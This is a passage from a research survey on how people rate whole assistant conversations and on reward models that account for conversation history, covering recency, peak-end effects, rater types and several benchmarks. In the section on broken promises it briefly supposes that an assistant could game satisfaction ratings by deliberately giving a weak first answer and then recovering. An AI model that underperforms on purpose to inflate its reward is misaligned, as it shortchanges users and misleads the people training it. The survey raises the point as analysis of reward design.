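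The two columns for one model allow a fairer comparison, because the same worker rated both the replies and the conversation. The whole-conversation score favoured the full BlenderBot more strongly in all three rows, including when workers rated how human or how interesting the chatbot seemed. This suggests that the overall score captures something the separate marks do not. However, a score from 1 to 5 can also carry more information than a yes-or-no mark, and the whole-conversation scores varied more when Smith and colleagues checked how repeatable the results were.

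In *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022) also had the same people rate replies and conversations. They used 40 dialogues in which a person playing the system recommends films to another person. Five crowdworkers read each dialogue and rated three selected replies for relevance and interestingness. They then rated the dialogue on four aspects, such as whether the system understood the request and whether the user accepted a suggestion, and gave an overall impression from 1 to 5. They could not go back and change their reply ratings.

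In a regression, the reply ratings explained 58 per cent of the variation in overall impression. The four dialogue ratings explained 83 per cent, and adding the reply ratings raised this only to 84 per cent. However, raters scored only some of the replies in each dialogue, and a rater who generally liked a dialogue may have scored it higher on every aspect.

Of the relevant replies, 96 per cent came from dialogues that raters found satisfactory overall, compared with 43 per cent of the irrelevant replies. An irrelevant reply was therefore a much less reliable sign of the overall rating than a relevant one. Simply adding up scores for individual replies could also produce this pattern, if other replies made up for the irrelevant one.

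### Late turns and early turns

To find out which turns matter most, Smith and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the conversations in which workers rated a single model:

V = b₀ + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + … + b₆m₆

Here V is the final score and m₁ to m₆ are the worker's marks for the six replies, each averaged over the three measures. Each coefficient is the difference in the final score associated with a better mark on that turn, holding the other marks fixed. The coefficients tended to be larger for later turns. Smith and colleagues suggest this may be a recency bias, in which workers remember the latest turns more strongly when they give the final score. The data set has about 68 scored conversations for each of four models, which is small for comparing six coefficients.

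Two other studies had similar results. In the film dialogues, Siro and colleagues found that a successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall impression more than the preceding turns did. In *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2021) found that later turns affected ratings of chatbot conversations more, including spoken ones. Neither study gives a coefficient for the effect.

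The finding about films may reflect the effect of success more than that of position. A recommendation dialogue succeeds once the user accepts a suggestion, so success in the last turn often means that the whole task succeeded. When Siro and colleagues asked raters to explain their overall impressions, the raters mentioned success in the last interaction 10.8 per cent of the time. One was pleased that the system had recommended a good film at the end. Raters considered a dialogue inefficient if no suitable suggestion came within the first three exchanges, but they still found 64 per cent of these dialogues satisfactory overall.

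Psychologists have long studied both recency and its opposite, the primacy effect, in which early information shapes an overall judgement more than later information does. Smith and colleagues trace the primacy effect to work by Asch in 1946 and Anderson in 1965. In memory for lists, the two effects combine, so people remember items at the beginning and end better than those in the middle. Recency is stronger when people judge immediately after the latest information.

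This matters for conversation ratings because raters usually judge a conversation as soon as it ends, when recency should be strongest. A user who decides the next day whether an assistant was helpful may give more weight to how the conversation began. If so, training on immediate ratings would emphasize endings more than the user's later opinion would justify.

Early turns may also look less important than they are because they are harder to rate. In Smith and colleagues' conversations, the first replies were mostly greetings and pleasantries, and workers choosing between two models often split almost evenly on them. If the ratings of those turns are mostly noise, the regression coefficients for those turns shrink towards zero, even if a serious error in the first reply would have ruined the conversation.

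### The peak-end rule

According to the peak-end rule, people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, while its length matters little. Fredrickson and Kahneman proposed the rule after studies in which people watched short film clips. Suppose a user's satisfaction over five turns is 3, 5, 2, 2 and 4. The average is 3.2, but the rule predicts an overall rating of (5 + 4) / 2 = 4.5. Adding five more turns at 2 before the last one would lower the average to 2.6 but leave the prediction at 4.5.

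If real verdicts followed this rule, their dependence on history would be easy to model. On a five-point scale, a reward machine would need only five states to store the highest value so far. It would still need a labelling function to give the user's satisfaction after each turn.

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Modelling retrospective evaluation of situational interdependence in conversations*, Uno (2024) tested the rule on three-minute video calls between strangers who were looking for a partner for a later task. After each call, the participants answered ten questions about the situation, including whether their interests conflicted, who had more power and whether each knew what the other wanted. The answers describe the situation on five dimensions and do not rate how satisfying the conversation was.

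The participants had not rated the calls while talking, so Uno had a language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, read the transcript up to each utterance and answer the same ten questions as if it were the speaker. He took the highest of these estimates as the peak and the final one as the end. One version of the rule averaged the two, and another learned separate weights for them.

Neither version predicted the participants' answers significantly better than guessing the average answer every time. The plain average of peak and end did much worse than that guess on all five dimensions, while the weighted version did about as well on four and slightly worse on the fifth. A neural network that used the whole sequence of estimates did no better.

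The null result is weak evidence about human memory because the estimates were poor. Uno found that the language model usually gave the same answer to each of the first five questions throughout a conversation. If an estimate never changes, its peak, end and average are equal, so the data cannot distinguish the peak-end rule from any other. Uno also had the language model answer the questions once for the complete transcript. Its error was again larger than that of the constant guess on every dimension. For power, its average error was 0.75 points, compared with 0.43 for the guess.

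Uno defined the peak as the highest value, which is only one of several possible definitions. In a conversation with an assistant, the most intense moment may be the worst one, such as when the user discovers that a promised check never took place. Uno also cites a study by Strijbosch and colleagues in which people reported their emotional arousal during a virtual-reality film. The results suggested that the peak-end rule may not hold well for complex experiences. To test the rule properly on assistants, users would need to report their satisfaction during the conversation, but frequent questions could change the experience.

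### People who took part and people who read

A first-party rater judges a conversation she took part in, while a third-party rater judges one between other people. Ghazarian and colleagues compared the two kinds of rater on 687 spoken conversations between real users and a conversational agent. The users rated their own conversations. Later, an annotator marked whether each of the agent's responses had a problem and rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5.

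The average of the annotator's marks correlated reasonably well with the third-party ratings of whole conversations but not with the users' ratings. Ghazarian and colleagues point out that the annotators could reread the whole dialogue, whereas the users had only heard it and could forget what had happened. The ratings may also differ because a user knows what she wanted, how long she waited and whether the answer turned out to be useful, which an annotator can't reliably learn from a transcript. Annotators who have just looked for problems in every response may also base their overall rating on the number they found.

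The average sentiment of the users' own utterances also correlated well with the ratings of whole conversations, which suggests that part of the rater's internal state can be observed during the conversation. For the spoken conversations, the researchers estimated sentiment from both the words and the sound of the voice. A text transcript would lose the tone of voice.

In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) compared first-party and third-party ratings of written conversations. They used 1,920 dialogues with four chatbots, in which crowdworkers acted out an emotional situation over six turns and then rated the chatbot. They then collected three third-party ratings for each task in that data set. The correlation between the first-party and third-party ratings of the same dialogue was only 0.32.

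The readers also disagreed with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha for the overall rating was 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With agreement this low, even the average of three readers' ratings could hardly have a correlation above about 0.5 with any other measure. Much of the gap between users and readers may therefore come from noise in the readers' ratings rather than a shared third-party view that differs from the user's.

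GPT-4, given detailed instructions, matched the users' ratings more closely than the human readers did, with a correlation of 0.59. Svikhnushina and Pu suggest automated ratings as a compromise when first-party ratings cost too much. A model rates more consistently than three strangers working quickly, but that correlation still leaves about two thirds of the variation in users' ratings unexplained.

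Third-party ratings worked better for comparing chatbots than for judging single conversations. When Svikhnushina and Pu averaged the ratings for each chatbot, the correlation between users and readers rose to 0.97. But this figure came from only a few averages, and the rank correlation was 0.61, which was not statistically significant. The readers' ratings also did not show a difference between happy and unhappy situations that was clear in the users' ratings. Agreement on averages is of limited use for training an assistant, because the reward model has to learn which conversation was better and why.

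### The path of a conversation

Gooding and Grefenstette (2025), in *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, studied how people rated their own conversations with a modern assistant. Their data set contains about 2,100 conversations, averaging 8.7 turns. Participants chose the kind of task, described their goal in their own words and rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale.

Instead of scoring each reply, Gooding and Grefenstette described the path that the conversation took. They converted every message into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings are close together. With Uᵢ for the user's i-th message, Mᵢ for the assistant's reply to it, and d for the distance between two embeddings, some of their features are:

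- **Initial response distance**, d(M₁, U₁), which is small when the first reply stays close to the first message.
- **Volatility**, the average distance between consecutive messages.
- **Trend in relevance**, the slope of d(Mᵢ, Uᵢ) over the conversation. A positive slope means that the replies are moving away from what the user writes.
- **Maximum self-similarity**, the largest value of 1 − d(Mᵢ, Mⱼ) for any two replies, which is high when the assistant repeats itself.

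Other features record the length of pauses, the number of turns and the distance from the user's stated goal. Most of these quantities cannot be measured from a single reply. Repetition, for example, appears only across replies, and a fifth needless apology can irritate a user who did not notice the first. Repetition was also one of the clearest predictors of satisfaction, with ratings about half a point lower for each increase of 0.1 in maximum self-similarity.

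Gooding and Grefenstette then tested how well these features predict which of two conversations a user rated higher, a task where random guessing would be right half the time. For each of 76 users, they trained a model on the other users' data and tested it on that user's pairs of conversations, 5,423 pairs in total.

| Information used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Path and timing only | 68.20% |
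| Transcript, read by a language model | 70.04% |
| Both | 80.17% |

The difference between the first two figures is not statistically significant, but the improvement from combining the two methods is. The methods disagreed on 38.7 per cent of pairs. If the averages applied evenly to all pairs, both methods would be right on about 50 per cent, both wrong on about 12 per cent, and exactly one right on the rest. A perfect rule for choosing between them could then reach about 88 per cent, so the combined model achieved a little over half of the possible improvement.

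This result shows that a verdict is related to properties of the whole path that a language model can miss when asked for one overall judgement. It doesn't show that the words of a conversation matter no more than its rhythm, because the embeddings come from the words, even though the features discard most of the content. The model that used the path was also trained on thousands of users' ratings, while the language model worked from a prompt that the researchers had refined by hand. The language model could probably do better with the same training.

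### Broken promises and recoveries

In the second half of the study, Gooding and Grefenstette looked at how pairs of features combine. For each pair, they fitted a curved surface showing predicted satisfaction for every combination of the two values. They ranked the pairs by the difference between the surface's highest and lowest points, then examined the top four.

One of these pairs was initial response distance and volatility. Predicted satisfaction was lowest when the first reply was close to the user's message but the rest of the conversation was volatile, which the researchers call the "Broken Promise" effect. It was highest when a poor first reply preceded a very stable conversation. They conclude that users reward recovery, and that an assistant that corrects an early mistake may please users more than one that is mediocre throughout.

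The "promise" in this pattern is a first reply that raises expectations, measured by a distance between embeddings, and isn't necessarily an explicit promise. In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant what is on television. The assistant names the right programme but the wrong episode, apologises, and fails again. The user then changes the subject to a bottle of tea tree oil. A person who read only the last two exchanges would see the assistant identify the bottle and the user thank it and leave.

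In the strongest pairing, which concerned effort, satisfaction fell most when users stayed on one line of questioning while the replies became less and less relevant. In another pairing, staying on topic strengthened the effect of both good and bad trends. When replies became less relevant, predicted satisfaction was lower for conversations that stayed on topic than for equally unhelpful ones that wandered.

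No sum of separate reply scores can produce these patterns, because the effect of a good first reply depends on what comes later. A reward machine could represent a crude version of them with two states, one for conversations that started well and one for those that started badly, each with a different penalty for a later breakdown.

The effects may be smaller than these estimates suggest. For the strongest pairing, the surface's highest and lowest points are 12.03 apart, although ratings from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4. The extremes probably lie in corners of the surface with few or no real conversations. Gooding and Grefenstette also chose the four pairs because they had the largest effects among many candidates, which tends to produce overestimates. A test of the same four pairs on new conversations would be more convincing.

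Some simpler results also don't fit this explanation well. On its own, more volatility in the last few turns went with slightly higher satisfaction, which is surprising if users punish late breakdowns. Gooding and Grefenstette also report a negative coefficient for cohesion, although they write that more cohesion consistently means higher satisfaction. A large distance between messages can mean that the conversation has broken down or that the user got an answer and moved on to something new, and we can't distinguish these cases from the features alone.

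The surfaces also don't show that a poor start causes satisfaction. If it did, an assistant trained on such ratings could get a higher reward by deliberately giving a weak first answer and then improving. Users with difficult requests may instead tend to get a poor first reply and be especially pleased when the assistant eventually succeeds. In that case, a deliberately weak answer to an easy request would only annoy users.

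### Clinicians and the final reply

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026) tests how current models respond to users who disclose suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The benchmark contains 718 simulated conversations, most with three user messages. Clinicians specified criteria for each conversation, such as acknowledging the person's pain or giving the number of a crisis line. To check the automated scoring, three licensed clinicians independently judged replies by four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, in 75 of the conversations.

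The clinicians agreed fairly well on whether a final reply met each criterion. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.64 over 2,908 judgements. This statistic compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Rein and colleagues also asked the same clinicians to rate 492 single assistant turns from these conversations as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and to judge whether each was fit to send. The clinicians' agreement was close to chance, with a kappa of about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for fitness to send. The researchers withdrew these ratings and made no claims about how the models' behaviour changed from turn to turn.

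The two tasks asked different questions, so the results don't show that experts can judge a conversation's end but not its parts. Whether a reply includes a crisis line has a fairly clear answer, while whether it is "safe" or "fit to send" depends much more on personal standards. Even among the criteria for final replies, the clinicians agreed on about 90 per cent of those about resources but 75 per cent of those about recognising distress. Rein and colleagues attribute the lower figure to unclear instructions about whether a reply had to name the distress or could simply act on it.

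Kappa can also be low when raters rarely disagree. Suppose two clinicians each call 95 per cent of turns safe. By chance they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 per cent of turns. If they agree on 91 per cent, kappa is only (0.91 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.05. Rein and colleagues make the same point about criteria that replies almost always or almost never meet. Their clinicians agreed on disclaimers 93 per cent of the time, yet kappa was 0.27. Still, a kappa near zero means that a developer could not rely on the ratings to pick out the bad turns.

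The benchmark also provides no evidence of a recency effect. Its scores depend only on the final reply because the clinicians, who could see the whole conversation, were told to grade the last assistant turn. Rein and colleagues also tried having their automated judges give credit for a criterion met in any turn. On multi-turn conversations, this lowered the judges' agreement with the clinicians from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.61. Rein and colleagues expected a large drop because the clinicians had been told to grade the last turn, and they say the comparison doesn't show which rule is right.

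The choice of rule affects an assistant's incentives. Rein and colleagues examined 200 conversations in which a model had recognised the crisis but missed a criterion about resources. In 21 per cent of those with several turns, the model had pointed to human help earlier but left it out of the final reply. A final-turn rule gives no credit for that earlier help. It would also mark the promised check as missing if the assistant had reported it halfway through the conversation. An assistant trained on such grades would learn to repeat everything important at the end. The repetition may be worthwhile in a crisis, but it could be tiresome in an ordinary conversation.

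### Why correlations do not reveal the weights

To improve people's ratings of whole conversations, a developer needs to know how much a better reply at a given point would raise them. Regressing these ratings on ratings of individual replies does not measure this, because a person's rating of a reply can depend on what came before it.

Suppose a rater's verdict on a conversation is the average quality of its six replies, but her mark for each reply is the average quality of the conversation so far. Her sixth mark is then identical to her verdict. A regression of the verdict on the six marks would give the sixth mark a coefficient of 1 and the other five a coefficient of 0, which looks like extreme recency. Yet improving the first reply by one point would raise the verdict as much as improving the last one. Smith and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that workers may take accumulated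 improvements into account when choosing between later replies.

The regression can also miss the indirect effects of early replies. If the first reply misunderstands the request, the user may spend the next four turns correcting it, which will lower the marks for all four. Because the regression holds those later marks fixed, the first reply's coefficient leaves out most of the damage that reply caused.

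The quality of replies can also change over a conversation. Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, had 38 people rate single replies in a 23-turn negotiation exercise. Ratings for replies by a fine-tuned Llama 3 model fell over the dialogue, while those for human-written replies rose. On the five-point scale for overall quality, the gap widened by 0.029 points per turn, or about 0.6 points from the first turn to the last. With such a model, serious faults may be concentrated near the end. Ratings of late replies could then best predict ratings of whole conversations because good and bad conversations differ near the end, even if raters would penalize an early fault just as severely.

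To separate these explanations, researchers could place the same error in either the second or the tenth reply of one transcript and randomly assign readers to the two versions. For the promised check, they could keep the closing reply identical and vary only whether the opening contains a promise. None of the studies of verdicts described here did this.

Only third-party raters can judge edited transcripts, and their ratings often differ from users' ratings. To study users, researchers would have to introduce the fault into live conversations at a randomly chosen turn and let each conversation continue. Conversations with and without the fault would no longer match in wording after that turn, but the difference in their average ratings would include the effects of everything the fault led the user and the assistant to do next.

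## Tests of reward models that take history into account

An assistant trained with a reward model that reads only the last exchange learns to treat every user alike, as the payoffs of the promised check showed. Giving the reward model the whole transcript removes that limit, but it may still ignore most of the text or use it differently from the raters whose verdicts it should predict. An experiment can therefore support any of three claims: the input contains the history, the model uses the history, or the model uses it as raters do.

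The promised check shows how to tell these claims apart. Take two openings, one with a promise and one without, and two closing replies, one that reports a check and one that is silent about it. If r is the reward model's score, then

D = [r(report | promise) − r(silence | promise)] − [r(report | no promise) − r(silence | no promise)]

measures how much the promise changes the value of the report. With the payoffs of the promise machine, D = (0.4 + 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.5) = 0.6. A model that adds up separate scores for separate replies always has a D of 0. Access to the transcript makes other values possible, and a D clearly different from 0 shows that the model uses the opening. To find out whether it does so as raters do, a developer would need human verdicts on the same four conversations. The experiments below do not measure D, so what they show depends on who supplied the labels and what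 the baseline was.

### A hidden state learned from total scores

*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* turns its picture of a rater with hidden information h into a model that developers can train. The label of a trajectory ξ is a sum of rewards that depend on h:

G(ξ) = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

Training adjusts R, the update rule δ and the starting value h₀ until the predicted sums are close to the labels. Individual steps have no labels. The hidden state is the memory of an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that passes a list of numbers from step to step and learns what to keep in it. This memory serves the same purpose as a reward machine's state. Most methods for learning automata require someone to specify the events, but this one does not.

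The researchers compared four designs:

- **No memory.** The network scores each step separately and adds the scores.
- **Total from the final memory.** An LSTM reads the trajectory and predicts its total. The reward for a step is the change in the predicted total when the network reads that step.
- **Reward at each step.** An LSTM predicts a reward from its memory after every step, and the total is the sum.
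- **Reward at each step, with a shortcut.** The reward also depends directly on the current step, so the memory only has to hold what earlier steps contribute.

The experiments tested the designs on four navigation tasks and a modified moon-landing game. In the Key task, an agent earns rewards in a treasure zone only if it has already visited another zone to collect a key, but the state contains only the agent's position, not whether it has the key. A program supplied all the labels. The table gives the mean squared errors for Key.

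| Design | Error in totals | Error in single rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.764 | 0.011 |
| Total from the final memory | 0.360 | 0.010 |
| Reward at each step | 0.488 | 0.002 |
| Reward at each step, with a shortcut | 0.391 | 0.001 |

All three designs with memory predict totals far better than the one without. However, the design with the most accurate totals is hardly better than the one without memory at predicting single rewards. A reward model for conversations could likewise score whole conversations accurately but credit the wrong replies.

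The researchers then trained agents using the learned models, which supplied the rewards and a memory that was added to the agent's state. Agents that used the shortcut design came closest to the performance of agents given the true rewards and the true hidden state, and outperformed them on two of the five tasks. Agents that received the true rewards without the hidden state performed poorly because correct rewards alone did not overcome state aliasing.

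These experiments also provide direct evidence that the model uses history. The researchers limited the memory to two numbers and plotted them. For Key, the plot separates the steps before the agent had the key from those after. In a similar battery-charging task, the researchers designed paths for the agent by hand, and the memory followed the charge level along them. But the labels came from a program and were designed to require memory, so the results don't show how people use history. To imitate unreliable raters, the researchers swapped labels between trajectories. On all but one measure, they had to swap at least 30 per cent of the labels before the shortcut design did as badly as the memoryless design did with clean labels. However, random swaps do not imitate a bias that all raters share.

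A reward model that reproduced such a bias exactly might not be a good training target. If people followed the peak-end rule, an agent trained on their predicted judgments might neglect everything between the peak and the end. The researchers raise this problem in a footnote and don't resolve it, but argue that a reward model has to represent the bias either way.

### A weight for every step

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used comparisons made by people and let some steps count more than others. A transformer is the kind of neural network on which language models run. The model keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but gives each clip τ of an agent's behaviour a weighted score:

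S(τ) = Σₜ wₜ r̂ₜ

The reward r̂ₜ depends on the clip up to step t, while the weight wₜ depends on the whole clip, including later steps. An attention layer compares each step with every other and, for each step, distributes a total weight of 1 over the clip. The weight wₜ is the average share that step t receives, so the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a clip has three steps with rewards of 1, 1 and −1. With equal weights it scores 0.33, but with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 it scores −0.6. The model can therefore represent a rater who judges a whole clip as bad because it ends badly.

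The tasks involved simulated robots: an ant-like one that walks through a maze, others that hop or walk, and an arm that moves objects. Kim and colleagues supplied the human labels themselves, comparing 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per task. They trained policies on the learned rewards and compared their scores (higher is better) with those of policies trained on a Markov reward or on the LSTM with the shortcut. They repeated the experiments with labels from a program that adds up the benchmark's own reward for each step.

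| Task group | Labels from | Markov | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | people | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Maze | program | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Hopping and walking | people | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Hopping and walking | program | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Robot arm | people | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Robot arm | program | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

In the maze, the Preference Transformer led the Markov model by 29.2 points with human labels and by 23.7 points with the program's labels, which are based on sums of Markov rewards. So most of its advantage in the maze does not require human judgements that depend on history. Kim and colleagues suspect the model uses history to construct a reward that is easier for the agent to learn from.

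For hopping and walking, the Preference Transformer led the Markov model by 21.3 points with human labels but only 0.5 with the program's labels. This difference would make sense if people responded to something that a Markov reward cannot express. However, most of the 21.3 points come from one of the four data sets, on which the Markov model averaged 11.6 with a standard deviation of 30 over eight runs. Another result is easier to interpret. With 300 human comparisons, the Preference Transformer taught a hopping robot to do two backflips in one jump, which requires a reward that tracks the number of rotations. A Markov reward failed to teach the robot to do this.

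These scores measure trained policies and do not show directly which model predicts new preferences better. A model that predicts preferences well can still produce a weak policy, because policy training drops the weights and uses r̂ₜ alone as the reward. In the three-step example, the agent would receive a total reward of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for a clip that the model expects raters to dislike. The policies in the table also had no memory. When Kim and colleagues gave them the previous step's predicted reward as an additional input, the average score in the maze fell from 49.4 to 37.8. They attribute this to a training algorithm whose settings other researchers had tuned for Markov problems. The extra input also carries much less information about the past than the memory that agents received in the LSTM experiments.

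### From one sentence to fifty

In dialogue, the simplest experiment is to vary how much of the conversation the reward model receives. Cuayáhuitl, Ryu and colleagues (2018) did this with small talk between people in *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents*. They replaced some of one speaker's replies with random replies from other dialogues, then scored each dialogue by adding 1 for each real reply and subtracting 1 for each random one. A dialogue of eight turns with three random replies scores 5 − 3 = 2. By varying the number of replacements, they turned 17,877 original dialogues into 149,308 for training, and made another 8,704 for testing.

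They then trained neural networks on windows of 1, 3, 5, 10, 25 or 50 sentences, ten times for each length. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was weak with one or three sentences, moderate with five, and strong with ten or more, with the highest at 25. The dialogues averaged between seven and eight turns, with one contribution from each speaker per turn, so a window of 25 sentences covered most of them completely.

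The longer windows clearly helped, but this was almost inevitable because the label counts random replies over the whole dialogue, and a network cannot count replies outside its window. In the published algorithm, the random replies also always come first, so the last few sentences of a dialogue are usually genuine whatever its score. The label is still only a sum of marks for separate turns, so an earlier promise, contradiction or mood never changes the value of a later reply. The experiment shows that the networks used the additional text, but not whether doing so would help them predict human verdicts.

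Cuayáhuitl and colleagues also report a higher correlation than the 0.40 that Serban and colleagues obtained for an earlier reward predictor. The earlier predictor had to match crowdworkers' ratings, which vary from person to person, whereas the newer one had to match a number that a program calculated without error.

### Comparing replies or comparing conversations

For *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected human judgements of single replies and whole conversations. Language models and image tools turned 15,604 opening questions into about 52,600 dialogues with text and pictures. Annotators judged single turns on four criteria, such as whether a reply fits its context, and conversations on five, such as whether the assistant completed the crucial steps. The data set contains 32,459 sets of these preferences.

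Chen and colleagues trained reward models on two kinds of comparison. In a *prefix preference*, two replies y⁺ and y⁻ follow the same history z = (x₁, y₁, …, xₖ), and the annotators prefer y⁺. In a *chain preference*, two whole conversations c⁺ and c⁻ start from the same question x₁. Training minimises the average of

−log σ(r(y⁺, z) − r(y⁻, z)) for prefix preferences, and

−log σ(r(c⁺, x₁) − r(c⁻, x₁)) for chain preferences,

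where σ is the S-shaped Bradley-Terry curve. The test questions did not occur in the training data. Prefix preferences led to models that captured human judgements better, while direct training on whole conversations often missed finer distinctions.

This result concerns the form of the feedback, not the importance of history. Both kinds of model receive the full history, and the comparison has no baseline without it. Prefix preferences may be easier to learn from, because each one isolates the effect of a single reply.

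Models trained on people's preferences between conversations could also predict their preferences between replies, and vice versa. The models trained on conversations transferred better, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the greater stability of people's overall preferences. In another test, they trained models on the first few turns of conversations and evaluated them on later turns. Accuracy improved as the training data included more turns, with the amount of data and computing held equal, although the benefit shrank further into the conversation. The models may have learned to use a longer history, or the training examples may just have become more like the test examples.

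Chen and colleagues also used six existing models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judges without training them on these preferences. The judges read the conversation and scored it on the annotators' criteria. Their average correlation with human scores was between 0.18 and 0.24 for single turns, and between 0.09 and 0.19 for whole conversations. Having the history in the input was clearly not enough for the models to use it as the annotators did, though some of the mismatch may come from noise in the human scores.

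When the judges had to choose the better of two options, they agreed with people 50 to 54 per cent of the time on turns and 51 to 55 per cent on conversations, where guessing would give 50, so the drop from turns to conversations appears only in the scores. Agreement rates can also be misleading. GPT-4.1 gave the same mark as the annotators for consistency of style in 68 per cent of cases, but the correlation between its marks and theirs was only 0.05. A judge can get this result by nearly always giving the most common mark, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the models were guessing. Stronger judges have appeared since, so these figures should not be used to describe current models.

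### Faults spread over several turns

*MUSIC*, published in December 2025, creates new preference pairs without human raters to try to make up for data in which the two conversations differ only at the end. Starting from part of an existing conversation, Gemini 1.5 Pro plays both the user and the assistant in two continuations of up to five turns. In the better continuation, the assistant answers the user normally. In the worse one, it rewrites each request into a related but different one and gives a good answer to that instead. The transcript leaves out the rewritten requests, so the replies seem fluent but miss the point.

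The researchers added about 31,000 such pairs to 73,000 pairs from Skywork, a public preference data set, and trained a reward model based on Gemma 2, a nine-billion-parameter language model. The baseline was the same model trained on the Skywork pairs alone. In the main test, an assistant wrote two, four or eight candidate replies at each of three turns, and a reward model chose the one to continue with. Gemini 1.5 Pro then compared the finished conversations, reading each pair in both orders. It preferred the conversations guided by the new reward model, generally by a wider margin when there were more candidates. On RewardBench, a test made up mainly of single-turn comparisons, accuracy rose from 85.7 to 87.2 per cent.

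The added pairs spread a fault over several turns, but recognising it requires little memory because each bad reply fails to answer the message just before it. A model that scored every exchange separately and added the scores could identify the worse conversation and still have a D of 0. To test memory, the pairs would need replies that are good on their own but contradict one another or fail to keep an earlier promise. In the main test, too, the candidates at each turn share the same history, so the reward model only has to decide which reply best suits that history.

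The number of passes through the training data is another possible explanation for the gain. Each model trained for 2,500 steps with 64 examples per step, or 160,000 examples. If each example is one pair, the baseline went through its data about 2.2 times and the new model about 1.5 times. The researchers recommend fewer than two passes to avoid overfitting, so the baseline may have been at a disadvantage. A better control would have trained on 31,000 extra pairs that differ only in the last turn.

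*MUSIC* used no human raters. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the training conversations, played the user in the test, and judged the results. The paper therefore supports the claim that its reward model selects replies that Gemini 1.5 Pro prefers, but it does not test whether people would agree. It also does not test whether training an assistant on the rewards would improve it, because the assistant's parameters stayed the same throughout.

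### When averaged turns predict the whole

A plain average of turn scores can predict the score of a whole conversation very well, though it should miss much of what matters if later verdicts depend strongly on earlier turns. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated 810 conversations between nine chatbots and users with psychological vulnerabilities such as depression or mania. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and scored every turn for risk, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the whole conversations. The correlation between the average turn score and the conversation score was 0.87, so the average accounts for about three quarters of the variation in conversation scores.

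This is evidence that scoring each turn separately can sometimes replace scoring the whole conversation. Separate scores may be enough for an auditor who wants to know which conversations were dangerous. Dangerous advice is also visible in the reply that contains it, unlike a broken promise whose only sign in the final turn is a missing report.

The figure is less informative about how turns combine. A conversation ended when the simulated user judged that the chatbot had failed in a clinically relevant way, or after ten turns. Risk tended to rise as conversations went on, so the average, highest and final turn scores must often move together. A judge who followed the peak-end rule could therefore also produce scores that correlate highly with the average. If the turn judge also reads the earlier messages, its scores already include some of the history that the average appears to leave out.

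The conversations also differed greatly. Some chatbots were safe with almost every user and others were risky with most, and any sensible pair of measures will agree on such broad differences. If these differences made up 60 per cent of the variation in both scores and the scores agreed on them perfectly, a correlation of only 0.675 in the remaining variation would be enough to produce an overall correlation of 0.87. Training depends on this remaining variation, because a reward model has to compare conversations that the same assistant had with similar users.

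A language-model judge may also be more likely than a person to give scores that resemble an average, because it has the complete text and applies the same written criteria to turns and to conversations. Like any third-party reader, it lacks the user's experience of the conversation, and it may miss features of how the conversation unfolded, such as repetition, that predicted users' satisfaction. In the audit, both judges came from the same family of models, which could make their scores agree for reasons unrelated to the conversations. Another judge, GPT-5.2, gave conversation scores that closely matched those of Claude Opus 4.5, but both models' scores could still differ from people's.

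Weilnhammer and colleagues compared the judges with clinicians. On single turns, the correlation between the turn judge and a clinician was 0.49 over 488 ratings, higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians. For whole conversations, a psychiatrist from the research team rated a third of the set, and agreement with the conversation judge was 0.73 on a statistic where 1 is perfect. These checks support the judges as measures of risk, but they do not show whether the average of *clinicians'* turn ratings would predict clinicians' verdicts on whole conversations, which the claim about raters depends on.

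The audit also shows that history can matter a lot even if the verdict on a conversation is close to an average over its turns, because an early reply changes what the user and the chatbot write next. In 482 conversations, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the chatbot's first clearly concerning reply with a safer version and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning than in an unchanged copy of the conversation, and the difference was still detectable five turns later. A reward model that scores turns separately could recognise the risk in each later reply, but the assistant would learn to avoid the first bad reply only if training also gave that reply credit for its consequences.

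## Experiments that train assistants on conversation-level feedback

Training on whole conversations can change an assistant's behaviour in two ways. The score can depend on how the turns fit together. For example, a report may score higher if the assistant promised it earlier. The algorithm can also give an early reply credit for what happens later, which helps even if the score is only the sum of separate marks for each reply. Moving from turn-level to conversation-level training usually changes both the score and how credit is assigned, so a difference in results doesn't show which change caused it.

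Four experiments published between 2019 and 2025 trained dialogue models on conversation-level feedback or something close to it. In all but the first, language models replaced the human raters.

### Chatbots that became cheerful

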